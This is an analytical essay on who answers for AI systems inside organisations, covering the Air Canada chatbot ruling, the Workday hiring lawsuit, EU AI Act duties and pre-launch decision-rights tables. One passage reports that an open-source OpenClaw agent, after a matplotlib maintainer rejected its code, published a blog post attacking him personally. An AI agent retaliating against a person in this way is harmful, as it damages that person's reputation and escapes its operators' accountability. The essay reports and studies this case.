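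The two descriptions may not have been in force at the same time. When the disclaimer attracted attention in April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a companion to the Bing search engine and said the company would change it at the next update, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. But the October terms are contradictory even without the later note, because Microsoft added the terms for Actions in the same revision that called Copilot entertainment.

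The consumer terms containing the disclaimer do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the $30-a-month version for businesses, unless it specifically adopts them. Some coverage therefore exaggerated the contrast between the disclaimer and Microsoft's marketing. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot 'entertainment only' while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the disclaimer with Microsoft's pitch of an indispensable AI co-worker, but the price in its title is for the business version.

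Microsoft's explanation fits a common pattern, in which a description stays in use after the product has changed. ITPro traced similar wording back to 2023, but someone added the word "only" in October 2025. The lawyers may not have known how much the product had changed, or may have known and preferred the broadest disclaimer available. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reports that some people on social media suspected the company of protecting itself in case things went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also warn users about errors without calling their products entertainment, so Microsoft hardly needed that word to give a warning.

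### Does the vagueness suit everyone?

The suspicion about Microsoft applies more widely. Teams may understand what their systems do and keep the descriptions vague because it suits them. At the insurer, product staff would keep a feature that improves their figures, lawyers would avoid a fight over banning it, and engineers would avoid rebuilding it. If something went wrong, each team could say that nobody had told them.

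Participants told McCormack and colleagues that company bonuses often depended on goals such as certifying a system, which gave staff a reason to do the minimum or even lie. Some outside auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing an official report. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts present leaders with options that trade profit against bias, and leaders choose mainly on profit. Those leaders may not understand the mathematics, but they have been told about the trade-off.

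Companies can also adopt formal requirements mostly for show. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which companies required fairness testing to signal their commitment to fairness, but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to do it.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 watching meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with the task at hand and skipped fairness and validation. Another team completed its risk templates only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. Data scientists often dismissed concerns even when someone raised them directly.

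The team that filled in its forms for clients came close to deliberate pretence, but most of the people Nahar and colleagues observed thought the forms had nothing to do with them. These people saw the forms as extra paperwork and the risks as minor compared with the next client deadline. The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers could not record the meetings, so their notes may have missed some of what people said.

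A follow-up experiment involved 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Some read AI-generated stories about surprising and severe harms that a system like theirs could cause, while others read more ordinary stories. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms and found about five times as many new categories of harm. If people already understood the risks and were keeping quiet, the stories should not have made so much difference. Still, employees risk little by taking part in a study, and the same person might be less forthcoming about a feature that their bonus depends on.

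Deliberate vagueness is probably less common than a convenient lack of curiosity. The lawyers' approval can go out of date without the insurer's product manager hiding the closures from them. The manager may just see no reason to send an update, and a target for handling time makes such a reason easier to miss. An honest oversight would have the same result, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

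The best clues are what people did when they could have corrected the record. If an engineer pointed out that the approval did not mention closures and the product manager sent the lawyers a new description that week, the earlier silence was probably a mistake. If the product manager replied that it was better not to reopen the question, the silence was probably deliberate. Messages from before the harm are more useful than interviews afterwards, when everyone has a reason to remember knowing less.

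## Who is legally answerable for what the system does?

If the insurer closed a customer's complete file, the customer would sue the insurer, which issued the policy. They would not have to find out which team misunderstood the system or whether anyone kept quiet on purpose. A company is a legal person that generally answers for what its staff do in their jobs, and most statutes place duties on "the employer" or "the deployer" without naming anyone inside it. This makes it easier to get compensation, but the company still has to work out who should have noticed the closures and who should have stopped them.

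### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page on the website, which said that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, claimed the discount within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides still could not agree on a refund.

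In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Under that doctrine, a business must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, and it owes damages if a customer loses money by reasonably relying on a careless mistake.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". That claim is often attributed to the airline itself. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said, and that customers did not have to check one part of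 the site against another.

To decide all this, the tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained, or who was supposed to keep its answers consistent with the bereavement page. An employee knew by February that the chatbot was misleading customers, but the decision does not identify who could correct the chatbot or take it offline.

The case is good evidence that a company cannot simply deny responsibility for what its chatbot says, although a small claims decision does not bind other courts. It is weaker evidence about disclaimers, because Air Canada's separate defence based on its contract terms failed when the airline did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

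### When a supplier can be sued

Air Canada had to answer for its own website. But when an employer buys software to screen job applicants, a rejected applicant may want to sue the supplier as well as, or instead of, the employer.

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday's software, which many employers use to handle applications, and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

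US laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for it. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be liable as an employer if its customers have delegated to it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

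The judge contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The judge did not think it mattered that software did this work instead of a person reading CVs.

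At the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were also exempt, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

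The judge ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She let his claims of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that Workday's software rejected anyone.

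In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. More than 15,000 people joined. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

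Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

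Workday points out that applicants who gave statements described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long run of rejections weaker evidence against the software. The features could still have had an effect, because most job applications fail anyway, and a tool could raise the failure rate for older applicants without any individual applicant seeing an unusual outcome.

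The lack of records may be a bigger obstacle. Workday says the data handed over in the case does not include ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Applicants also cannot see which employers switched on which features. Workday's website once advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which is hard to reconcile with the description of Workday as a vendor that makes no decisions, although both could be accurate for different customers. If the judge accepts that everything depends on each employer's settings, a supplier could be liable in principle but still very hard to sue.

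### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act

Moffatt and Mobley both relied on laws that predate modern AI. The EU AI Act specifies more precisely who must do what, and a company's duties under the Act can change when the company changes how it uses a system.

Those duties depend first on the provider's stated intended purpose. A system is high-risk if that purpose appears on a list in the Act. The list includes filtering job applications, so the recruitment software that drifted into automatic rejections would be high-risk. The insurer's claims model probably would not, because the entry on private insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

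Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives an AI system a high-risk purpose that the original provider did not intend. An employer does this, for example, if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants when the chatbot's provider never offered it for recruitment. The employer then takes on the provider's duties, which include managing risks, writing technical documentation and checking before use that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

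The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A clause in a supplier's terms could therefore leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

The recruitment software is a harder case, because its vendor sold it for recruitment and it was high-risk from the start. Switching on automatic rejections would make the employer a provider only if this were a substantial modification. The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed. If the vendor's documents already offer automatic rejection, the employer can probably use it and remain a deployer, even if it had internally approved the software only to help recruiters decide what to read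 first.

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. The duty to suspend use applies even if staff have followed the instructions, and the deployer must then inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

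All of this falls on the deployer as an organisation, which has to decide for itself who may order a suspension. Perez points out that it is unclear who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Article 14, which contains the "stop" button requirement, governs how the provider designs the system. The design must also help overseers understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. An employer that became a provider by repurposing a chatbot would have to meet these requirements itself, even though another company runs the model. It could perhaps do so by building a way to disconnect the chatbot from its recruitment software. This would stop the rankings but leave the model running for everyone else.

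None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that took effect in July, postponed the whole part of the Act that contains them. The dates below come from *Article 113* as amended and from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
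| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

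Cooley notes that a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline can stay there without new obligations until its design changes significantly. Employers that buy recruitment software before December 2027 could therefore remain outside these rules for years. The exemption might continue even if an employer starts automatically rejecting applicants based on the software's recommendations, because this can be done without changing the software's design. For systems that public authorities use, Cooley gives a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

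Applicants in the EU can meanwhile rely on older laws. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under data protection law when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. The agency could not avoid those rules by pointing out that the lender made the final decision.

### Naming an individual

The AI Act requires deployers to choose people to oversee the system, but its fines fall on the companies and other organisations that provide or deploy it. The UK's Senior Managers regime goes further for banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulators a statement of what that manager is responsible for.

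If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can take action against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. The regulator has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or end the breach. A manager who asked the right questions and acted on the answers should therefore avoid liability even if the system failed.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main financial regulators, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. In 2018 TSB had moved its customers to a new computer platform run by another company in the same group, which left many of them unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure TSB checked whether this supplier was ready. TSB itself had already been fined £48.65 million. A bank that buys an AI model from a supplier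 would face much the same questions about what its executives checked, although this case did not concern AI.

If the claims insurer were British, regulators could look up which executive was responsible for claims or for technology, and ask what that person had done to find out how claims were being closed. The executive would find it much harder to answer that question with "the lawyers approved it". But the regime does not guarantee that anyone close to the system can stop it. The executive may be several levels above the engineer who discovers the problem, and can be blamed for a system they barely control because a statement names them as responsible. Regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime, so its main effect may be on what executives ask before anything goes wrong.

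### Four barriers to accountability

Even with a named executive, it can be hard to establish who should answer for a particular harm. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers: many hands, bugs, scapegoating, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum, revisits these barriers in the context of machine learning.

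Nissenbaum's main example of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware protections and poor handling of early reports. With AI, more companies are involved. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes supply chains in which one company provides the data, another the model and a third the product, often with little documentation of who depends on whom. One model's outputs may also become another model's inputs or training data, which makes an error hard to trace to its source.

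Bugs are a barrier to accountability when people treat software errors as inevitable and nobody's fault. With machine learning, people choose to release a model at a given error rate and to send its rejections without checking them. A company might overlook those choices by describing a wrongful rejection as part of the 5 percent error rate it expected.

Scapegoating means blaming the computer. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot came close to this, and the tribunal readily rejected it. Scapegoating can work better inside a company, where saying "the system did it" may end a conversation about who switched on the feature.

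Software owners often use a licence to disclaim responsibility for any harm their software causes. Microsoft's terms for the actions Copilot carries out are a recent example.

Nissenbaum thought these barriers could be overcome. She proposed clearer standards of care for people who build software and, in some cases, strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm even if it was not at fault. She also wanted to keep liability separate from accountability. Several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm, but they would normally share the cost of compensating the victim.

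### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, companies and software contain no actor who could fill the role that Bovens's definition requires, so nobody can be held accountable while the arrangement lasts. They distinguish these accountability failures from the kind of barrier described above.

Twenty conditions produce this result, according to a study based on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven were legal experts and seven worked on both social and technical questions. Each condition has a diagnostic question, such as whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harm, or whether the person who is formally responsible has the authority to intervene. People who build AI systems may also never have heard of the professional standards meant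 for them, a condition that came up in the interviews but not in the papers.

The researchers then applied their questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers with models from companies such as OpenAI. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally.

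The agent had accounts under a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could work out who was running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent posted an apology, then kept submitting code to other projects.

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. They found no evidence that people deferred too readily to the software, that anyone argued it was too complex to govern, or that commercial pressure overrode accountability.

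The count makes OpenClaw look worse than the evidence warrants. Any software, including a spreadsheet, would get the same answer to questions such as whether it is a legal person, has the characteristics of a human being or can learn from consequences. The researchers worked from three public sources and acknowledge that the count may be so high because they chose an unusually autonomous agent.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues place the 17 conditions on a scale according to how hard they are to fix. An organisation can solve some with ordinary measures, such as deciding who is responsible for what. Many others would require new laws or different commercial incentives. No reform can remove those at the far end, such as a machine's inability to feel remorse. In many cases, then, accountability is impossible only until organisational practices, laws or incentives change, which is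 a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests.

The law may also offer more recourse than the paper implies. The paper treats OpenClaw's licence, which disclaims all liability, as a sign that nobody in the supply chain is accountable. But the licence is an agreement with the software's users, and Shambaugh was not using it. He could still have a claim against the agent's operator, perhaps for defamation. The paper also counts the lack of legal action as evidence that legal accountability was missing, but it may show only that nobody tried to hold anyone liable.

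### Can the law just make the deployer pay?

One objection to Nguyen and colleagues is that a court can order whoever deployed the system to pay, even if the system feels no remorse. One of their own interviewees, a computer science professor, compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner. The researchers accept that the law can hold people liable regardless of fault, but they say this relocates or contains the problem without restoring accountability.

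The reply is largely right about compensation. Moffatt was paid without anyone establishing how the chatbot went wrong or whose mistake it was. The same approach would work for the insurer's customers, and legislators could extend it to cases where a victim can't prove negligence.

Holding the deployer liable works less well when nobody knows who the deployer is. Shambaugh could not have sued an operator nobody could identify, and even an identified operator might be abroad or have no money. Countries dealt with the same kind of problem for cars by requiring number plates and insurance. They could require something similar for agents, but such a rule would be hard to enforce against people who run open-source software at home.

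There can also be more than one party that might be answerable. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, while Mobley says the customers delegated those decisions to Workday. Under a rule that "the deployer pays", the employers would be liable, though they may not know how the tool ranks people and cannot correct it. Making the supplier pay would put pressure on the company that can correct the tool, but not on the employer that chose to reject people automatically.

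Existing no-fault rules are narrower than the reply suggests. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. But it covers only injury, property damage and data loss, not purely financial loss or discrimination. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a business. The directive would not cover Moffatt's fare, Mobley's rejections or Shambaugh's damaged reputation.

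Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensating for a harm from halting it, correcting it and preventing the next one. A large enough payment may persuade a company to prevent further harm, but C$812.02 is unlikely to persuade an airline. Some courts and regulators can order a company to stop a system, though usually only after somebody has complained and gathered evidence. If the insurer lost a lawsuit over one wrongly closed file, it could pay that customer and close another 400 claims the next morning, unless someone at the company had the authority to turn off the step that closes claims.

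## How can decision rights be assigned before launch?

The insurer could have settled who had that authority before the claims model went live. It would have needed to write down what the model was for, list it with the company's other AI systems, name someone accountable for it, divide the powers over it, and decide which later changes needed a new approval. For a system of this size, this fits on two or three pages.

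### Authorised and forbidden uses

The insurer's statement of authorised use might read: "The model orders the queue in which reviewers read new claims." A product manager could still argue that closing the files at the back is a more efficient way to run the queue. The insurer could settle some of these arguments in advance by listing forbidden uses, such as closing a claim because of its score, changing what a claimant receives, and judging reviewers by how often they agree with the model.

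These limits are more useful if they describe events that someone can check. An auditor can test "no claim changes status until a reviewer has opened the file" by comparing two columns in the claims software's log. "Reviewers should treat the score as a guide" has the same weakness as the limits on facial recognition and COMPAS. The statement should also include any assumption the approval depends on, such as a reviewer opening every file. Engineers who never see the legal advice might still read a one-page statement.

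An inventory lists every system the organisation uses, so that people can find these statements later. Under the FDIC (2024) version of SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, an entry should cover the model's purpose, its actual or expected usage, any restrictions on use, the people responsible for developing and validating it, and how long it should remain valid. The FDIC is a US bank regulator. Recording purpose and actual usage separately is useful because they can differ. Someone updating the insurer's entry would have had to write "ordering the queue" under purpose and "ordering the queue and closing 400 claims a day" under usage.

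An inventory of models could still miss the closures, because the model did not change and a separate rule closes the 400 lowest-scoring claims. The US guidance that replaced SR 11-7 does not count such simple rules as models. The Australian Government requires agencies to register use cases instead, which suits the insurer better because "closing claims" would need its own entry, whatever software closed them.

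The accountable owner should probably be the head of claims, because the claims department decides what happens to a claim and benefits when claims move faster, even though an engineer may understand the model better. SR 11-7 made business units generally responsible for the model risk that came with their strategies. The owner also needs a deputy and a proper handover on leaving. The College of Policing's *Suggested roles and responsibilities*, written for police forces in England and Wales, describes one such handover. The project lead who introduces an AI tool passes it to a product manager, who then oversees monitoring and contingency plans.

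### Who may do what

The College of Policing's list also requires the head of information security to authorise deployment, and puts the project lead in charge of closing a project down safely. It does not name anyone who can pause a tool that officers are already using. It is easy to leave such a gap when a list starts from job titles. A table that starts from the powers themselves makes an empty cell obvious. The insurer's might look like this:

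| Power | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a use | Chief risk officer | The head of claims proposes it, the lawyers must agree that it is lawful, and an independent model reviewer reports on tests of that use |
| Change the system | Lead engineer | Only within the authorised use; any change that lets a score alter a claim's status, payment or deadline counts as a new use |
| Override an output | Any claims reviewer | No written justification; the software records the override |
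| Pause | Head of claims or the engineer on call | Either can act alone |
| Restart | Head of claims | The model reviewer must first agree that the problem is fixed |
| Retire | Head of claims | Reviewers must have another way to sort the queue |

The insurer would have caught the automatic closures by following the "change" row. The request reaches the lead engineer as an ordinary software ticket, but it alters the status of claims, so the engineer has no right to approve it. It goes to the chief risk officer as a proposed new use. The lawyers then reply that their advice assumed a reviewer, and the model reviewer reports that the engineers tested only the ranking. The chief risk officer now has facts that had been scattered across three teams, and must decide whether to approve the change. The officer could still approve it, perhaps on condition that the insurer writes to claimants for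 the missing pages before closing anything.

This depends on an engineer remembering the rule, so a technical limit is more reliable. If the scoring software's account can read claims but not change their status, the new feature will not work until someone grants that permission, and the insurer can reserve that step for the chief risk officer. SR 11-7 similarly called for allowing only approved people to change program code and for logging every change.

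Overrides also provide evidence about how well a model works. SR 11-7 told banks to analyse why staff overrode a model, because frequent overrides often mean the model needs revision. The line manager who made recruiters justify every override in writing was suppressing that evidence. The "pause" row needs more detail than fits in a table, including what evidence justifies a halt.

### Changes that need a new approval

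Bank guidance usually leaves it to staff to judge whether a change is "material". The people making that judgement often want the change to go ahead, so a list of specific events is safer. For the claims model, the insurer might require a new approval when:

- a score starts to affect something new, such as a payment or a deadline
- the model scores a new type of claim or reads a new type of data
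- the supplier replaces the model, or engineers rebuild it using a different method
- reviewers stop opening some of the files
- the number of files per reviewer rises by more than a quarter, or managers set a target that rewards agreeing with the score

The last two are changes in how people work, and no software release process would detect them. The list will still not cover every case, so staff also need someone who can decide doubtful ones quickly. At the insurer, that would be the chief risk officer.

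Other changes happen without anyone at the organisation requesting them. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, notes that suppliers often update models unannounced, and cites a study that measured how the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023. Iyer recommends looking for such changes instead of relying on a record of them. The insurer could run the same 500 old claims through the model every week and investigate if their order changes.

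### When functions disagree

Many organisations would put all this in a RACI chart. For the task "change the claims software", the chart might mark engineers as responsible (they do the work), the head of claims as accountable, the lawyers as consulted and risk staff as informed. Suppose the lawyers object to the automatic closures. The chart shows that the head of claims had to consult them, but not whether their objection stops the change. The head of claims may think consulting means listening and then deciding, while the lawyers may assume nobody would go ahead over a legal objection and so not escalate it.

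McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* similarly argues that people marked responsible, accountable or consulted can all end up with a vote or a veto. Junior staff who have been given a decision then hesitate to make it without everyone's support, and it goes back to their superiors.

McKinsey's alternative, DARE, sorts people into deciders, advisers, recommenders and those who carry out the decision. Only deciders have a vote, and advisers cannot delay a decision by demanding more analysis. Bain's RAPID, which appeared in the Harvard Business Review, also separates deciding from giving input, but adds a role for people who must agree before a recommendation can go forward. The insurer could use that role to let its lawyers block a change, whereas under DARE the head of claims could overrule them.

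The insurer's table gives the lawyers a veto only on whether a use is lawful. If they think the closures will annoy customers, they can advise against them, but the chief risk officer decides. It makes sense to keep such vetoes few and narrow, because each one can stall a harmless change.

Neither scheme comes with much evidence. McKinsey offers no comparison of organisations that use DARE with those that use RACI, and it sells advice on the subject. People can also ignore any chart. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a task force whose rules called for the chief executive to make the final decision on one matter in a meeting with four people whose input was critical. Instead, all 12 members of the executive team took part in the contentious final meeting.

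AI agents make RACI charts harder to fill in. Iyer points out that a harmful action could trace back to the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the team that maintains a tool or the manager who approved the system, and that a standard RACI chart doesn't show which of them owns it. Iyer suggests naming an owner for each component and for each point where one team's output becomes another team's input.

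Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong at such a point, although it used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model. It averaged people's income over a longer period, and an automated debt-recovery process then treated that average as their actual fortnightly earnings. This produced about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. At the insurer, the equivalent point lies between the software that scores claims and the software that closes them. An owner there would have had to ask whether a low score justified closing a file.

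Iyer's evidence for the wider argument is limited. The paper scores hypothetical teams against a set of failures and assumes that teams running agents have no owners at these points. It can show what follows if that assumption is true, but not how often real teams lack these owners.

### Practice in banking, government and standards

SR 11-7 gave the model owner "ultimate accountability" for a model's use and performance, but said that separate control staff should have the authority to restrict its use. Those staff could also let a bank use a model before validation, but only temporarily and within limits. The separation makes sense because the owner usually gains from wider use of the model. At a company run this way, risk staff could have limited the automatic closures without persuading the head of claims.

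In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which warns about misusing sound models. The new guidance still calls for a clear statement of purpose, named individuals for key activities, and further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. But its governance section no longer defines a model owner or gives control staff authority to restrict use, and it describes inventories as "common industry practice". The guidance is not binding, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

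The regulators argue for a looser text because practices that work at one bank may not suit another. This is reasonable, since a small bank with three simple models has little use for a separate control department. Excluding generative AI and agents is harder to defend in the long term. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, explains that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving" and promises a request for information about how banks use them. Until that request leads to new guidance, US banks have less official guidance on who should own an AI agent than SR 11-7 gave them on who should own a credit-scoring model.

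The Australian Government divided the work differently in a pilot framework for its agencies. It asked them to name one person responsible for how staff use the system's outputs, another for monitoring its performance and safety, and another for its data. Where feasible, one person should not hold all three roles. At the insurer, the head of claims would answer for the closures, and someone with no stake in handling times would count how many of the closed claims had complete files. The weakness is that nobody has to answer for the whole system, and any of the three could plausibly be at fault for a wrongly closed claim.

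Australia's current policy requires each use case to have an accountable owner, who can delegate tasks. The policy dates from December 2025, according to ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers. Senior "accountable officials" keep a register of these owners, and agencies must tell the Digital Transformation Agency when they change an accountable official, according to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants. The Australian Government also asks agencies what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning at each point that calls for judgement. An agency would struggle to answer that for a claim that nobody opened.

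Two frameworks apply more widely but are less specific. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, emphasising policy, objectives and continual improvement. Iyer finds that both describe what an organisation should achieve but deliberately leave out how a team assigns ownership, arranges on-call cover or decides to reverse a change. If so, the insurer could adopt either one and still have to decide for itself who may allow a claim to be closed based on a score.

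### Records made before the decision

A table of powers does not show whether anyone used them properly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations write a record of each consequential decision before acting on it. The paper is written mainly for the companies that build the most advanced models, but it recommends that banks, hospitals and insurers keep the same record.

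The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the organisation could still stop or undo it. Somebody would later add the outcome. For the closures, the record might show that product staff supplied figures on handling time, that an engineer warned that the lowest 400 scores would sometimes include complete files, and that the chief risk officer went ahead because reviewers could reopen the files.

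Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch being approved. The challenge also has to come before the decision, because a warning that an engineer records a week after launch shows that someone disagreed but comes too late to change the decision. They add that "the name is decoration" unless the record can lead to a correction or a sanction.

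One proposal is to keep a separate register for agents, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent gets a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's own words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system should log what the agent does, so that the agent cannot edit its own history. For an agent that answers emails about late deliveries, the purpose might be "tell customers where their parcel is", which would not require permission to issue refunds.

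Expiry dates seem especially useful, since a forgotten agent would then switch off instead of continuing to run. But an agent that expires on a holiday weekend may leave customers without answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey commissioned by a vendor of control tools, and advise treating its results as rough. In that survey, 82 percent of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, and only about one in five had a process for retiring them.

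They also set a test for any organisation that claims to be in control of its systems. A checkable answer must contain:

- an identifiable person who made the decision, and not a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect
- a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested with independent observers, or else an honest statement that neither has happened

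The insurer could meet this with a short paragraph. In it, the insurer would name the head of claims and the chief risk officer, give the date of the table, report that three of 14 proposed changes were revised after an objection, and admit that nobody had yet tried to turn off the closing step. A regulator would learn more from that admission than from a long description of the company's governance. Having to give a single name is awkward for organisations where a committee approves models, but the chair could sign for the committee and record who disagreed.

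These proposals have not been tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them with 50 older mechanisms, including referees, flight recorders and sunset clauses, and describe these as "principles, not proof". They accept that none of the theories they draw on shows that the proposals will work. Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for this kind of decision review. People may think harder before signing their names, but they may also get better at protecting themselves in what they write.

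### Would a named owner become a scapegoat?

Critics of naming individuals worry that the person named will be whoever is easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. The term borrows from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In EPIC's summary, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

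On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only lessen a crash, not prevent it. Uber relied on Vasquez to respond, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

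The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed decisions that Uber had made. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during testing without fully replacing it, removed the second operator from each car, and rarely checked the camera footage that would have shown operators looking at their phones. People typically lose concentration when they supervise a machine that nearly always works, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised that risk.

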